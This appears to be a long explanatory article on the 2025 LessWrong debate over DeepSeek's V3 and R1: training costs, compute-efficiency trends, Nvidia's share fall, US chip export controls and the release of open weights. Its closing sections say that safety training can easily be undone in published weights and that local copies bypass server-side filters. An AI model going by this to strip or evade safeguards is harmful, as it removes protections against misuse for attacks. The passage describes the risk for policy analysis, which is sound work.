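# The Alignment Forum and LessWrong debate over DeepSeek R1, open weights and export controls, January to March 2025

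## DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and what they cost to train

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of a quantitative hedge fund. On 26 December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model, and on 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Both came close to the best American models of the time on standard tests. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at under $6 million, while the largest American technology companies were spending about $10 billion a year on AI. It also published the weights of both models (the parameters, set in training, that determine how a model behaves), so anyone could download, run and modify them. Over the next two months, people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI argued over what the releases meant for US export controls on chips, the open release of weights, and competition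 between the United States and China.

Most of that argument took place on LessWrong, an open discussion site whose users have written about AI risks for many years. The Alignment Forum is a smaller, linked site where only members can post. They are mostly researchers who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. The DeepSeek posts were largely about economics and policy, and they appeared on LessWrong, several after being published elsewhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote some of the longest, republishes his newsletter there, and on 29 January a link post, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, linked to an essay by Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic.

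### How V3 became R1

DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that it better predicts each next token in a text. V3 is a mixture of experts, meaning that most of the network consists of many small sub-networks (the experts) and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. In each mixture-of-experts layer, every token passes through one shared expert and 8 of 256 others. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or about 5.5 percent, to process any one token, and the computation per token grows with this smaller number. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the design through a Google translation system of 2020 and the French company Mistral's Mixtral model of January 2024, as evidence that V3's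 architecture had precedents.

R1 starts from the pretrained V3 and adds reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's outputs and training makes outputs like the better ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature by DeepSeek's researchers, describes the process. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question, and writes a group of attempts. A program scores each attempt by its final answer alone. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, with a penalty for changing too much at once. This process uses no examples of good reasoning. On a 2024 American high-school mathematics competition, the share of problems that the resulting model, R1-Zero, solved on a single try rose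 from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training.

R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore went back to the pretrained V3 to make R1. It trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning again, fine-tuned on roughly 800,000 samples, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning aimed at helpfulness and harmlessness. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's longer paper, reports that R1 scored 79.8 percent on the same competition, against 79.2 for o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 led by 75.7 to 71.5. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million tokens of R1's output, compared with OpenAI's $60 for o1.

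### The $5.576 million

The famous $5.576 million figure is for training V3. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed for sale to China under an early version of the US export limits. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, so 14.8 trillion took 2.664 million. Two smaller stages, one to lengthen the texts the model can handle and one to turn it into a usable assistant, brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours. The figure is based on an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

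DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 in January 2025. It later included one in a revised version of the R1 paper, and the Nature article refers readers to its supplement for the cost.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: longer context | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
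| R1: making the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Both models | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Mowshowitz and others had rightly said that the $5.5 million left out the step from V3 to R1. That step turned out to add only $294,000. The best outside estimate, in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, had been too high, at about $1 million. Epoch AI based this estimate on the published training details and flagged the number of attempts per training step as the input it knew least about.

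The V3 sum has larger omissions. DeepSeek itself wrote that the sum excluded "prior research and ablation experiments". Ablation experiments are trial runs in which developers remove or change one component at a time to see what it contributes. The sum also leaves out the cost of buying the chips, building the cluster, paying salaries and gathering data. The policy writer Dean Ball, in remarks that Mowshowitz quoted in full and mostly endorsed, called the figure a marginal cost, meaning what one more run costs a company that already owns the machines and employs people who know how to use them.

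Estimates of DeepSeek's total costs are rough. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the American institute Ai2, made the most detailed one in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. He estimated that pretraining experiments alone would have used two to four times the computing power ("compute") of the reported run. He noted 139 technical authors on the V3 paper, cited estimates that the company had the equivalent of 20,000 to 50,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, and arrived at a yearly budget of around $500 million, or more than $1 billion at American prices. Nabeel Qureshi, another of the people Mowshowitz quoted, guessed at over $1 billion in chips, running costs in the hundreds of millions a year and at least $50 million more for staff. These are not independent measurements, and Lambert said that he did not know whether DeepSeek owned or rented its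 hardware, but the order of magnitude is believable. At DeepSeek's own rate of $2 an hour per chip, renting 20,000 to 50,000 chips would cost $350 million to $876 million a year, or somewhat less for A100s.

Some people went further and accused DeepSeek of lying. They commonly claimed that the company secretly held 50,000 H100s, the more powerful chip that US rules barred from China, and had trained its models on them. The number traces to *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, which put DeepSeek's stock at about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. That generation includes the H100 but also the H800 and the H20, both made for the Chinese market. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted that he had misstated this as "50,000 H100's" in interviews, and corrected it.

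Mowshowitz thought DeepSeek was capable of lying about the training run and had an obvious motive to do so, and he mocked a defender who thought it was above lying. But he still believed that DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s for about $5.5 million in direct costs, while spending orders of magnitude more overall, because nobody had produced good evidence of a lie and the compute estimates then in circulation agreed with the reported run. Epoch AI's arithmetic supports him. Given V3's size and the reported number of training tokens, the 2,048 chips needed to run at only about 23 percent of their theoretical speed to finish in 55 days. That rate is unimpressive for a skilled team, so there is no need to suppose a hidden cluster. The calculation does rely on DeepSeek's token count, which, as Amodei pointed out, outsiders cannot verify, although anyone can count the parameters of a published model.

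Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending depend on the size of its chip stock. Amodei accepted the estimate of 50,000 chips as a fair guess, valued them at about $1 billion, and concluded that DeepSeek's total spending was "not vastly different" from that of American AI labs. Lambert's numbers imply a wider gap, of ten times or more, between DeepSeek and the American technology giants. The popular contrast between $6 million and billions compared the cost of a single training run with the budgets of whole companies. For a like-for-like comparison, Amodei said his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, had cost "a few $10M's" to train.

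### Whether V3 was ahead of the trend

V3 was still several times cheaper to train than its American rivals, and LessWrong users turned to debating whether this was surprising. A useful measure here is the compute multiplier, which is how many times less compute a newer method needs to match an older one. With a multiplier of 2, training that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million. In 2020 Amodei and his colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone gave a multiplier of about 1.68 a year. By 2025 he guessed that the yearly figure, including hardware and engineering gains, was about 4.

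He argued that V3 was "on trend" by comparing it with Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote. At a fourfold efficiency gain each year, a model of Sonnet's quality should have cost three or four times less to train by January 2025. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by a factor of about two in compute, an estimate he considered generous to V3, so a cost eight times lower would be perfectly normal.

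The dates Amodei gives imply a cost reduction somewhat smaller than eightfold. He says DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024, which was 7 to 10 months after Sonnet. At a fourfold gain per year, training would become 2.2 to 3.2 times cheaper over that period. Doubling this to allow for V3's lower quality means V3 would be on trend if it cost 4.5 to 6.3 times less than Sonnet. If "a few" tens of millions means $20 million to $40 million, V3 actually cost between 3.6 and 7.2 times less, so it is about on trend, as he said. But the result depends heavily on the yearly gain and the quality allowance, both of which are judgements by the head of a competing company. Without the quality allowance, V3 is cheaper than the trend predicts. Even with the allowance, it is cheaper than predicted if the published yearly gain of 1.68 replaces his guess of 4.

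A separate estimate appeared in the comments on Alex Lintz's *The Game Board has been Flipped* (2025), a LessWrong post of late January about strategy for AI safety. The commenter, probably Vladimir Nesov, who writes often on the site about training compute, put V3's multiplier at 15 relative to GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of May 2024. This comparison is in arithmetic operations, or FLOP, instead of dollars. The standard approximation for training counts six operations per active parameter per token: two to compute the prediction and four to work out how each weight should change. For V3 that gives

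6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

OpenAI has not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4o. The commenter assumed 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, reasoning that clusters of 30,000 H100s existed when OpenAI trained the model. Such a cluster would need about eleven weeks at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, which is plausible but does not confirm the assumption.

The assumed compute for GPT-4o is 24 times V3's, not 15 times. The lower ratio fits a different estimate of V3's compute, posted under *Artemium's Shortform* on LessWrong, which used the chip-hours and assumed 40 percent utilization. That method gives about 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a ratio of 14. But the chips seem to have run at nearer 23 percent, so the estimate from the parameter count is better, and the raw gap between V3 and the assumed GPT-4o is wider than the commenter said. A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is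 more reliable, because Meta published its chip-hours. Simon Willison noted on his weblog that Meta used 30.84 million of them, 11 times as many as DeepSeek, for a model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thought looked weaker. Llama is not a mixture of experts, though, so it uses all of its parameters on every token.

The commenter also called V3 "somewhat 'on trend'", reasoning that Sonnet was better than GPT-4o with perhaps half the compute, so its multiplier over GPT-4o was at least 4, and that V3 reached about 16 more than half a year later. At Amodei's rate, however, going from 4 to 16 takes a full year, and the trend predicts only 9 to 13 at 7 to 10 months after Sonnet. V3 could still fit the trend if Sonnet's multiplier was somewhat above 4, which "at least" allows. V3 fits the trend poorly when compared directly with GPT-4o. A multiplier of 15 takes almost two years at fourfold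 a year, but OpenAI must have trained GPT-4o by the spring of 2024, less than a year before V3 unless it finished much earlier. Either GPT-4o was inefficient for its date, or it used less compute than the commenter assumed, or V3 was a real jump. Outsiders can't tell which without OpenAI's figures, so "on trend" is a fair description of V3 relative to Anthropic's best model but unproven relative to OpenAI's.

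Some kinds of multiplier also hold up better than others in larger runs. A more efficient architecture should keep most of its value when a developer uses a hundred times more compute, but better data may not. If part of V3's advantage came from carefully selected text, that part could be hard to scale. By the usual rule of thumb, in which model size and data grow together, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times as many tokens, and that much text of the same quality may not exist. The developer would then have to accept worse text, and the advantage would shrink. The alternative is to have an existing model write the data, which is a form of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), but the commenter observed that this requires a teacher already better than the model the developer wants to build. DeepSeek had used some distillation in V3's last stage,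 with an early R1-series model as the teacher. The commenter did not claim to know how much of the multiplier came from data, but expected the lasting effect to be small in any case, because American labs would have found most of the same techniques by the time they built their largest clusters.

### Nvidia's fall and the Jevons paradox

On Monday 27 January, a month after the V3 report and a week after R1, Nvidia's share price fell by 17 percent, which cut the company's value by about $600 billion. Over the weekend, DeepSeek's chatbot app had reached first place in Apple's US App Store. Mowshowitz thought the market was responding to the app and to a general mood, since the technical facts were old, and he bought more Nvidia shares that day. Amodei called the fall "baffling".

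The simple case for selling was that if good models need fewer chips, developers will buy fewer chips. The standard answer was the Jevons paradox, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked in a post that Mowshowitz quoted. In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines had raised Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for the cheaper power. Amodei made a similar argument about training. He argued that smarter models are so valuable that companies put every gain in efficiency into building better ones and keep spending as much as they can afford. SemiAnalysis dismissed talk of a chip glut but also found the Jevons paradox "overhyped".

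Whether the paradox applies depends on how elastic demand is. When the price of AI halves, total spending rises if people use more than twice as much of it (elastic demand) and falls if they use less than twice as much (inelastic demand). A commenter on Lintz's post argued that demand for AI was "textbook inelastic at current margins". They wrote that people would clean their driveways with milk if it became ten times cheaper, but that almost nobody had noticed a tenfold fall in the price of tokens. In their view, unreliability was holding AI back, and nobody had a killer application that needed only cheaper tokens.

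The same commenter also argued that DeepSeek would discourage investment. If a drug company could copy a rival's product and give it away without penalty, while neither firm could improve on it except at enormous expense, investors would leave the industry. The commenter said DeepSeek had done this to OpenAI, which had already cut its prices twice in response. The commenter therefore expected the news to delay artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do), whereas Lintz believed it would bring AGI closer. Another user answered that demand for a given drug is limited while demand for software is not, and someone pointed to Deep Research, OpenAI's new tool for writing long reports, as a product that cheap tokens had made possible. The original commenter agreed that the tool was useful but predicted that it would not increase total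 spending on tokens by much, and proposed checking in a year.

Analysts at the consultancy Bain found that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens consumed grew by 450 percent (Fortune, 2026). Using 5.5 times as many tokens at half the price means spending about 2.75 times as much. These figures don't cleanly measure elasticity, because the product changed along with the price. The Bain analysts attributed the growth to companies moving to newer models instead of keeping the savings, and to agents (AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps) using more tokens per query. The sceptic had said that quality was the bottleneck, and a good part of the new demand does seem to have come from better quality, but the improvement came sooner than the sceptic expected.

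In 2026, sellers of computing power still reported a shortage. In *There's not enough AI*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz collected remarks from that year's earnings calls. Alphabet's Sundar Pichai called his company "supply constrained", and Amazon's Andy Jassy expected demand to exceed capacity through 2027. Both men have an interest in saying this, so prices are stronger evidence. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5 and not far below the $60 that OpenAI was charging for o1 when DeepSeek offered R1 at $2.20. Cheap copies lowered the price of last year's abilities, but the labs could still charge about as much as before for the newest ones. According to the drug-company argument, they should have lost that income.

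## Whether the models showed that chip export controls work

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The first rules covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data links between chips. Nvidia kept the computing speed of its H100, slowed the links, and sold the modified chip in China as the H800. US officials noticed the mistake in the rules within a month but took until October 2023 to correct it, according to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes 6.7 times more slowly than the H100 but has faster memory. The faster memory makes the H20 good for running models, though it is poor for training them, because a chip running a model often spends more time fetching data than calculating.

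In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration added the AI diffusion rule, which extended licensing to most of the world and capped the number of chips that many countries could buy. The rule was meant to stop smuggling and to keep Chinese companies from building data centers abroad.

### Failure, or too early to tell

Some people thought that a strong Chinese model trained under export controls showed the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) went further and argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. They forced DeepSeek's engineers to use chips sparingly, while American engineers with plenty of chips had little reason to do so. Once China made its own leading chips, it would have both the hardware and the efficient methods. The commentary also pointed to a black market in chips and to companies'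 ability to rent chips in other countries.

DeepSeek's V3 report offers some evidence that scarcity drove innovation. It describes custom code that sets aside 20 of each H800's 132 processing units to manage traffic between chips, a direct response to the H800's slowed links. But this workaround doesn't show that DeepSeek did better than it would have with H100s, and Lin and Heim gave reasons to doubt that it did. They argued that American labs also work constantly on efficiency, because every lab has a limited budget, and that a shortage of chips means fewer of the experiments researchers need to find efficient methods. They also argued that if scarcity drove innovation, start-ups with little compute would be leading the field. This last argument is weaker than the others, since start-ups are usually short of money and staff as well.

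In late January, Heim and Huang also argued in the newsletter ChinaTalk that real restrictions on AI chips had started only in October 2023. DeepSeek had built a cluster of 10,000 A100s before any controls, and trained V3 on H800s, which performed much like H100s for DeepSeek's purposes. Chinese companies were still running data centers from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the controls to hurt Chinese companies when they needed to replace or expand their data centers.

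The timing argument is right about V3, which is nearly useless as a test of the 2023 rules. If earlier rules had limited DeepSeek to H20s, and computing speed was the bottleneck, the V3 run would have needed about 13,700 chips instead of 2,048, or a year instead of 55 days. That would have been difficult but possible for a company that reportedly had around 50,000 chips.

In an interview that Heim and Huang quoted, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said, "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips." They also cited his remark that Chinese developers needed four times the computing power to match the best foreign results. That figure is weaker evidence that the controls worked, because Liang was describing less efficient training and use of data, and V3 had since closed much of that gap. His remark about the embargo is better evidence, though a founder has reasons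 to blame the embargo.

Several defenders of the controls argued that stopping one good model was never a realistic aim. Ball (2025) argued in *What DeepSeek r1 Means* that the aim is to deny China a whole "AI computing ecosystem", because the economic and military benefits come from serving a model to millions of people. Heim and Huang estimated that AI companies spend 60 to 80 percent of their compute on running models. Some of that work also helps with training, since models such as o1 can write examples for their successors to learn from. The economist Samuel Hammond also saw chips as DeepSeek's main limit.

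In *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agreed that the controls mattered more than ever. He thought a lack of chips probably explained why DeepSeek had trouble serving its app to millions of new users. But he also concluded that China has enough of what advanced AI needs, large amounts of compute and some very skilled people, to build powerful systems even if it stays in second place. Many supporters of the controls left this out. He therefore wanted the United States to compete with China while cooperating on measuring dangerous capabilities, keeping AI systems under human control, and setting rules for military AI.

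### Amodei's case for a world with one leading power

The most ambitious defence of the controls was Amodei's essay. Zach Stein-Perlman posted the link on LessWrong under the title *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* and wrote in a one-line summary that it "corrects misconceptions and endorses export controls".

1. More training compute gives steadily better models. As an illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent.
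2. Companies spend their gains in efficiency on better models, so DeepSeek's techniques will go into American runs costing billions.
3. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
4. Several American companies will have that many chips. China will have them only if the export controls fail, because its own chips will not be competitive any time soon.
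5. If China gets them, the world will be "bipolar", with two powers that have such AI, and China may pull ahead by putting more of its talent and money into military uses. If it doesn't, the world will be "unipolar", at least for a time, and the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems can help to build smarter AI systems.

Amodei also argued that smuggling did not undermine the case for export controls. Of DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips, the H800s had probably shipped before the ban, the H20s were still legal, and any H100s must have been smuggled. He reasoned that if the controls had no effect, DeepSeek would have had only H100s. He thought a country could hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. He wanted the government to ban the H20 as well.

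Step 2 assumes that the cost of a given ability falls every year. If so, the number of chips needed to reach it also falls, and a company with too few chips can catch up later. Suppose that the first such AI takes two million chips and a Chinese company has 50,000, or one-fortieth as many. At Amodei's guess of a fourfold gain per year, the company could build an equally good system about 2.7 years later without buying any new chips. Some of that gain comes from better hardware, which the company would not have. With only the gain from algorithms, 1.68 times a year, the delay would be about seven years. The controls would therefore delay the company, and their value depends on what the leader does in the meantime. For the lasting advantage Amodei describes, the leader would have to increase its lead by using AI to improve AI, known as recursive self-improvement.

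This part alarmed Mowshowitz. He supported the controls, thought failing to enforce them would be a major mistake, and backed a ban on the H20. He also agreed that DeepSeek's shortage of chips was a sign that the controls were working. But he read the essay as a call to race into recursive self-improvement to gain a decisive advantage over China, and he was deeply disappointed to hear this from a company founded to make AI safe. He also doubted that the world would divide into two blocs. He thought there might be several rival American companies, and that governments might not control the labs and might even end up controlled by them.

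Amodei was more careful than that summary suggests. He wrote of "at least the possibility" of a durable lead, and said in a footnote that he did not want to deny China the medical and scientific benefits of AI. Still, the criticism mostly holds. Amodei never makes a strong safety argument for the controls, which is that a lead of a few years could let American labs slow down and test their systems. That argument also explains how Mowshowitz could endorse the controls while rejecting Amodei's case for them.

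### Doubts among people who work on AI safety

Before DeepSeek, many people who work on AI safety had high hopes for compute governance, the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the chips it needs. In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, Lintz made a "small update" against it, because export controls might not have time to take effect if AGI was only a few years away, and because DeepSeek's efficiency suggested that China might already have enough compute to build AGI. He still considered compute a very important lever, and noted that restrictions could become more effective because reasoning models use a lot of compute when they run.

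His worry about time is a problem for Heim and Huang, whose main defence was that controls act slowly. It is a bigger problem for Amodei, who expected the decisive systems in 2026 or 2027. Controls that work by limiting the chips available to the next generation of data centers will not help if the decisive systems arrive before those data centers are built.

*AI Strategy Updates that You Should Make*, a LessWrong post from the day Nvidia's shares fell, more bluntly advised readers to "ditch" any strategy that relied on denying China enough compute for frontier models. This was good advice for models near the frontier of early 2025, since 2,048 chips had been enough to train one, but it goes too far if it also covers later frontier models, because the post did not estimate how many chips they would need. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, argued that export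 controls remained important but that any safety strategy had to allow for very capable Chinese models.

A few months later, a LessWrong commenter questioned whether people worried about AI should want America to keep its lead. The commenter thought a US mistake would be good news if it slowed everyone down, or only the United States. Even a mistake that slowed America while helping others, such as selling off chips, might be good, because the others would make worse use of them. The commenter described China as a "fast follower", a country that reproduces advances soon after the leader, and said it had little interest in racing to AGI unless American labs provoked a race. The commenter admitted that Western control of the chip supply would make a ban on AGI research easier to enforce, but said they would give that up for a few more years.

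Another user objected that Liang had founded DeepSeek to overcome China's reluctance to innovate, and that V3's design was new. The commenter considered V3 an optimization. Whichever label is right, more chips would let a fast follower follow faster, which would put pressure on the leader to hurry, so it is far from clear that selling chips to China would provide the extra years.

DeepSeek's models also raised doubts about compute thresholds, which apply rules only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to identify the general-purpose models subject to its strictest rules. The Biden administration used 10²⁶ FLOP, first for reporting requirements and then, in the diffusion rule, for controls on exporting the weights of closed models. V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of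 the American one.

Mowshowitz still defended compute thresholds. His expectations about the leading labs are a good reason to do so. He thought they would apply DeepSeek's efficiency gains to ever larger training runs, in which case the models with new and unfamiliar abilities would still be above the threshold. Followers would later reach the same abilities below it. If efficiency improves fourfold per year, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁵ about 20 months later. A government can therefore use a fixed threshold to see what is coming, but not to contain an ability for long.

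### The rules after January 2025

Mowshowitz expected the diffusion rule to survive because of reports in late January that the Trump administration was considering a ban on the H20. He also suggested that Nvidia would be unwise to test the new president by designing more chips to get around the rules. But in May 2025, days before companies had to comply with the diffusion rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it.

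The H20 ban that he and Amodei wanted came in April 2025 and lasted about three months. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences again, according to Yicai Global's *US Allows Nvidia to Sell H200 AI Chips to China*. In August it asked for 15 percent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China (Caixin Global's *Nvidia welcomes US nod to sell H200 AI chips in China*, 2025). In December President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 for a 25 percent surcharge (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*, 2025). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and is several times better than the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing H200 licences by default and began to judge applications case by case.

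Very few H200 chips reached China at first, partly because officials in Beijing told some companies that they would approve purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, according to reporting cited in eNCA's *US allows Nvidia to send advanced AI chips to China with restrictions*. In late February a US enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, put the total at a "very small quantity". Yet The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that Kessler had pressed his own staff to approve sales faster. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in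 August, but each had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That is around 120,000 chips at $20,000 each, the price implied by Amodei's valuation of DeepSeek's stock. The number is probably lower, because the H200 is an expensive Hopper chip. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments, and gave no reason, according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The United States had issued new export rules the day before.

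Amodei and Mowshowitz had both treated the supply of chips to China as Washington's decision. For much of 2026, however, Beijing was reluctant to buy the chips that Washington was willing to sell. The Chinese government seems to have accepted a short-term shortage of good chips to build up its own chip industry. The Brookings commentary had warned of a similar outcome, but in this case China was partly imposing the scarcity on itself.

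### What DeepSeek trained on next

DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026. In November, Will DePue published evidence about the hardware behind them in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after Hopper. Exporting Blackwell chips to China requires a US licence, and nobody has reported one.

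A model's weights start out as random numbers, which a chip generates from a starting value called a seed. The numbers also depend on how the chip divides up the work, which depends on how many processor cores it has. Traces of these numbers survive training, so DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced the traces in published weights. V3 matched a Hopper chip, V4-Flash matched a Blackwell chip with 148 cores, and V4-Pro matched a Blackwell chip with 152. In total, he matched six models from four Chinese companies to Blackwell chips. The strongest match for each was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations, while a search that large should produce a match of about 8 by chance. His method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

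This is strong evidence that someone created V4's initial weights on Blackwell chips. It is weaker evidence that DeepSeek did the whole training run on them, though moving a run to other chips right after the start would be odd. It doesn't show where the chips were or that anyone broke the law. Heim and Huang pointed out in January 2025 that Chinese companies could use foreign cloud providers without breaching the controls, and DePue cites a report of 36,000 Blackwell chips going to Malaysia for ByteDance to use. It also doesn't settle the accusation that DeepSeek trained V3 on smuggled H100s, because an H100 and an H800 leave the same pattern.

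Amodei had written that the government was closing the loopholes, and Ball had expected Blackwell chips to widen the gap between the two countries. DeepSeek still seems to have had Blackwells within about 15 months. The supporters' claims about quantity held up better. DePue estimated that V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, and that the largest of the Chinese runs he examined took no more than about 3,000. Amodei had said that the controls were never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. He was concerned about millions, and nothing in these runs suggests that DeepSeek has close to that many.

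DeepSeek is also trying to do without Nvidia. Liang told investors that training on more Chinese chips was a priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering suitable ones as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. In June, Feng's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (2026) reported that Huawei chips had already refined a DeepSeek model after its main training, but that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training itself. In November, a Chinese newspaper reported that DeepSeek planned to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). If V5 matches the best models of its time, Amodei's assumption that Chinese chips would not compete any time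 soon will look much weaker.

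## The release of R1's weights and what it meant for safety

Published weights are files that anyone can copy, so they are harder for governments to stop at a border than chips. DeepSeek put the weights of R1 and R1-Zero on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. It also released six smaller models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, which it made by training open models from Alibaba (Qwen) and Meta (Llama) on R1's outputs, a method called distillation. R1's MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell it as long as they keep the licence notice. DeepSeek also explained its method and described two approaches that had failed. But it gave almost no details of the problems it used to train R1 with reinforcement learning, as a user quoted in Mowshowitz's *On DeepSeek’s r1* (2025) pointed out.

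Within days of the release, a developer had a compressed version of the full model running on two Apple desktop computers, producing text faster than most people read. Although DeepSeek can change its website or app, it can't change or withdraw a copy on someone else's computer.

DeepSeek's political censorship showed that when a company publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without the filters on the company's servers. On the official website, R1 would start to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, and then a filter would erase the answer. A copy of R1 on a user's own machine gave a reasonable account of the events, because most of the censorship happened on DeepSeek's servers. One tester still got many refusals from the smaller models, so some of the censorship was probably in the weights. Users can also avoid a server filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack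 by running the model themselves.

### The $450 reasoning model

Mowshowitz argued that releasing V3 was almost the same as releasing R1, because anyone with a good base model could now turn it into a reasoning model cheaply. He used an estimate of $2 million to $3 million from Anthropic's model Claude. The actual cost was $294,000, which strengthens his argument.

A week later he gave a far cheaper example, a reasoning model called Sky-T1 that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had built for $450. He mistakenly wrote that they had used DeepSeek's techniques. Campus Technology's *UC Berkeley Announces Sky-T1-32B Open Source AI Model* (2025) appeared on 15 January, five days before R1 came out. According to NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, the team's own account, the researchers started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with no special training in reasoning. They had QwQ,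 Alibaba's open reasoning model, solve problems in mathematics, coding and science, and discarded wrong answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rewrite QwQ's solutions in a tidier format. The team then trained the Qwen model to imitate about 17,000 of these examples, without reinforcement learning.

| Test (percent correct) | Qwen2.5 before training | Sky-T1 | QwQ (the teacher) | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
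| 2024 high-school mathematics competition | 16.7 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| Hard programming problems | 9.8 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 16.3 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 45.5 | 56.8 | 52.5 | 75.2 |

Sky-T1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1-preview on the mathematics and hard programming tests but fell far behind it in science. The $450 paid for 19 hours on eight H100s. It did not cover producing the examples or the much larger cost of training Alibaba's two models. NovaSky got only modest gains when it tried smaller models.

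Sky-T1 is good evidence that people can cheaply copy reasoning from a published model. But it isn't evidence of what R1 made possible, because it copied QwQ, which was already available. R1 was a better model to copy from. Teknium, a developer of open models, retrained a model called Hermes on 5,000 of R1's chains of thought and found that Hermes could then either reason at length or answer quickly, depending on its instructions.

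### Why Mowshowitz thought open weights could not be made safe

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training only adjusts the weights, so anyone who has the weights can undo it. Mowshowitz called this trivial and concluded that publishing a model also means publishing a version with no safeguards. *AI Strategy Updates that You Should Make* made the same point. Some users would direct a model without safeguards to plan terrorism, attack computer systems or try to improve itself.

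The only existing protection Mowshowitz knew of was that R1 and other current models were not capable enough to do the worst of these things. The other protection people proposed was for defenders to have better or more AI than attackers, but he doubted they could keep such a lead indefinitely.

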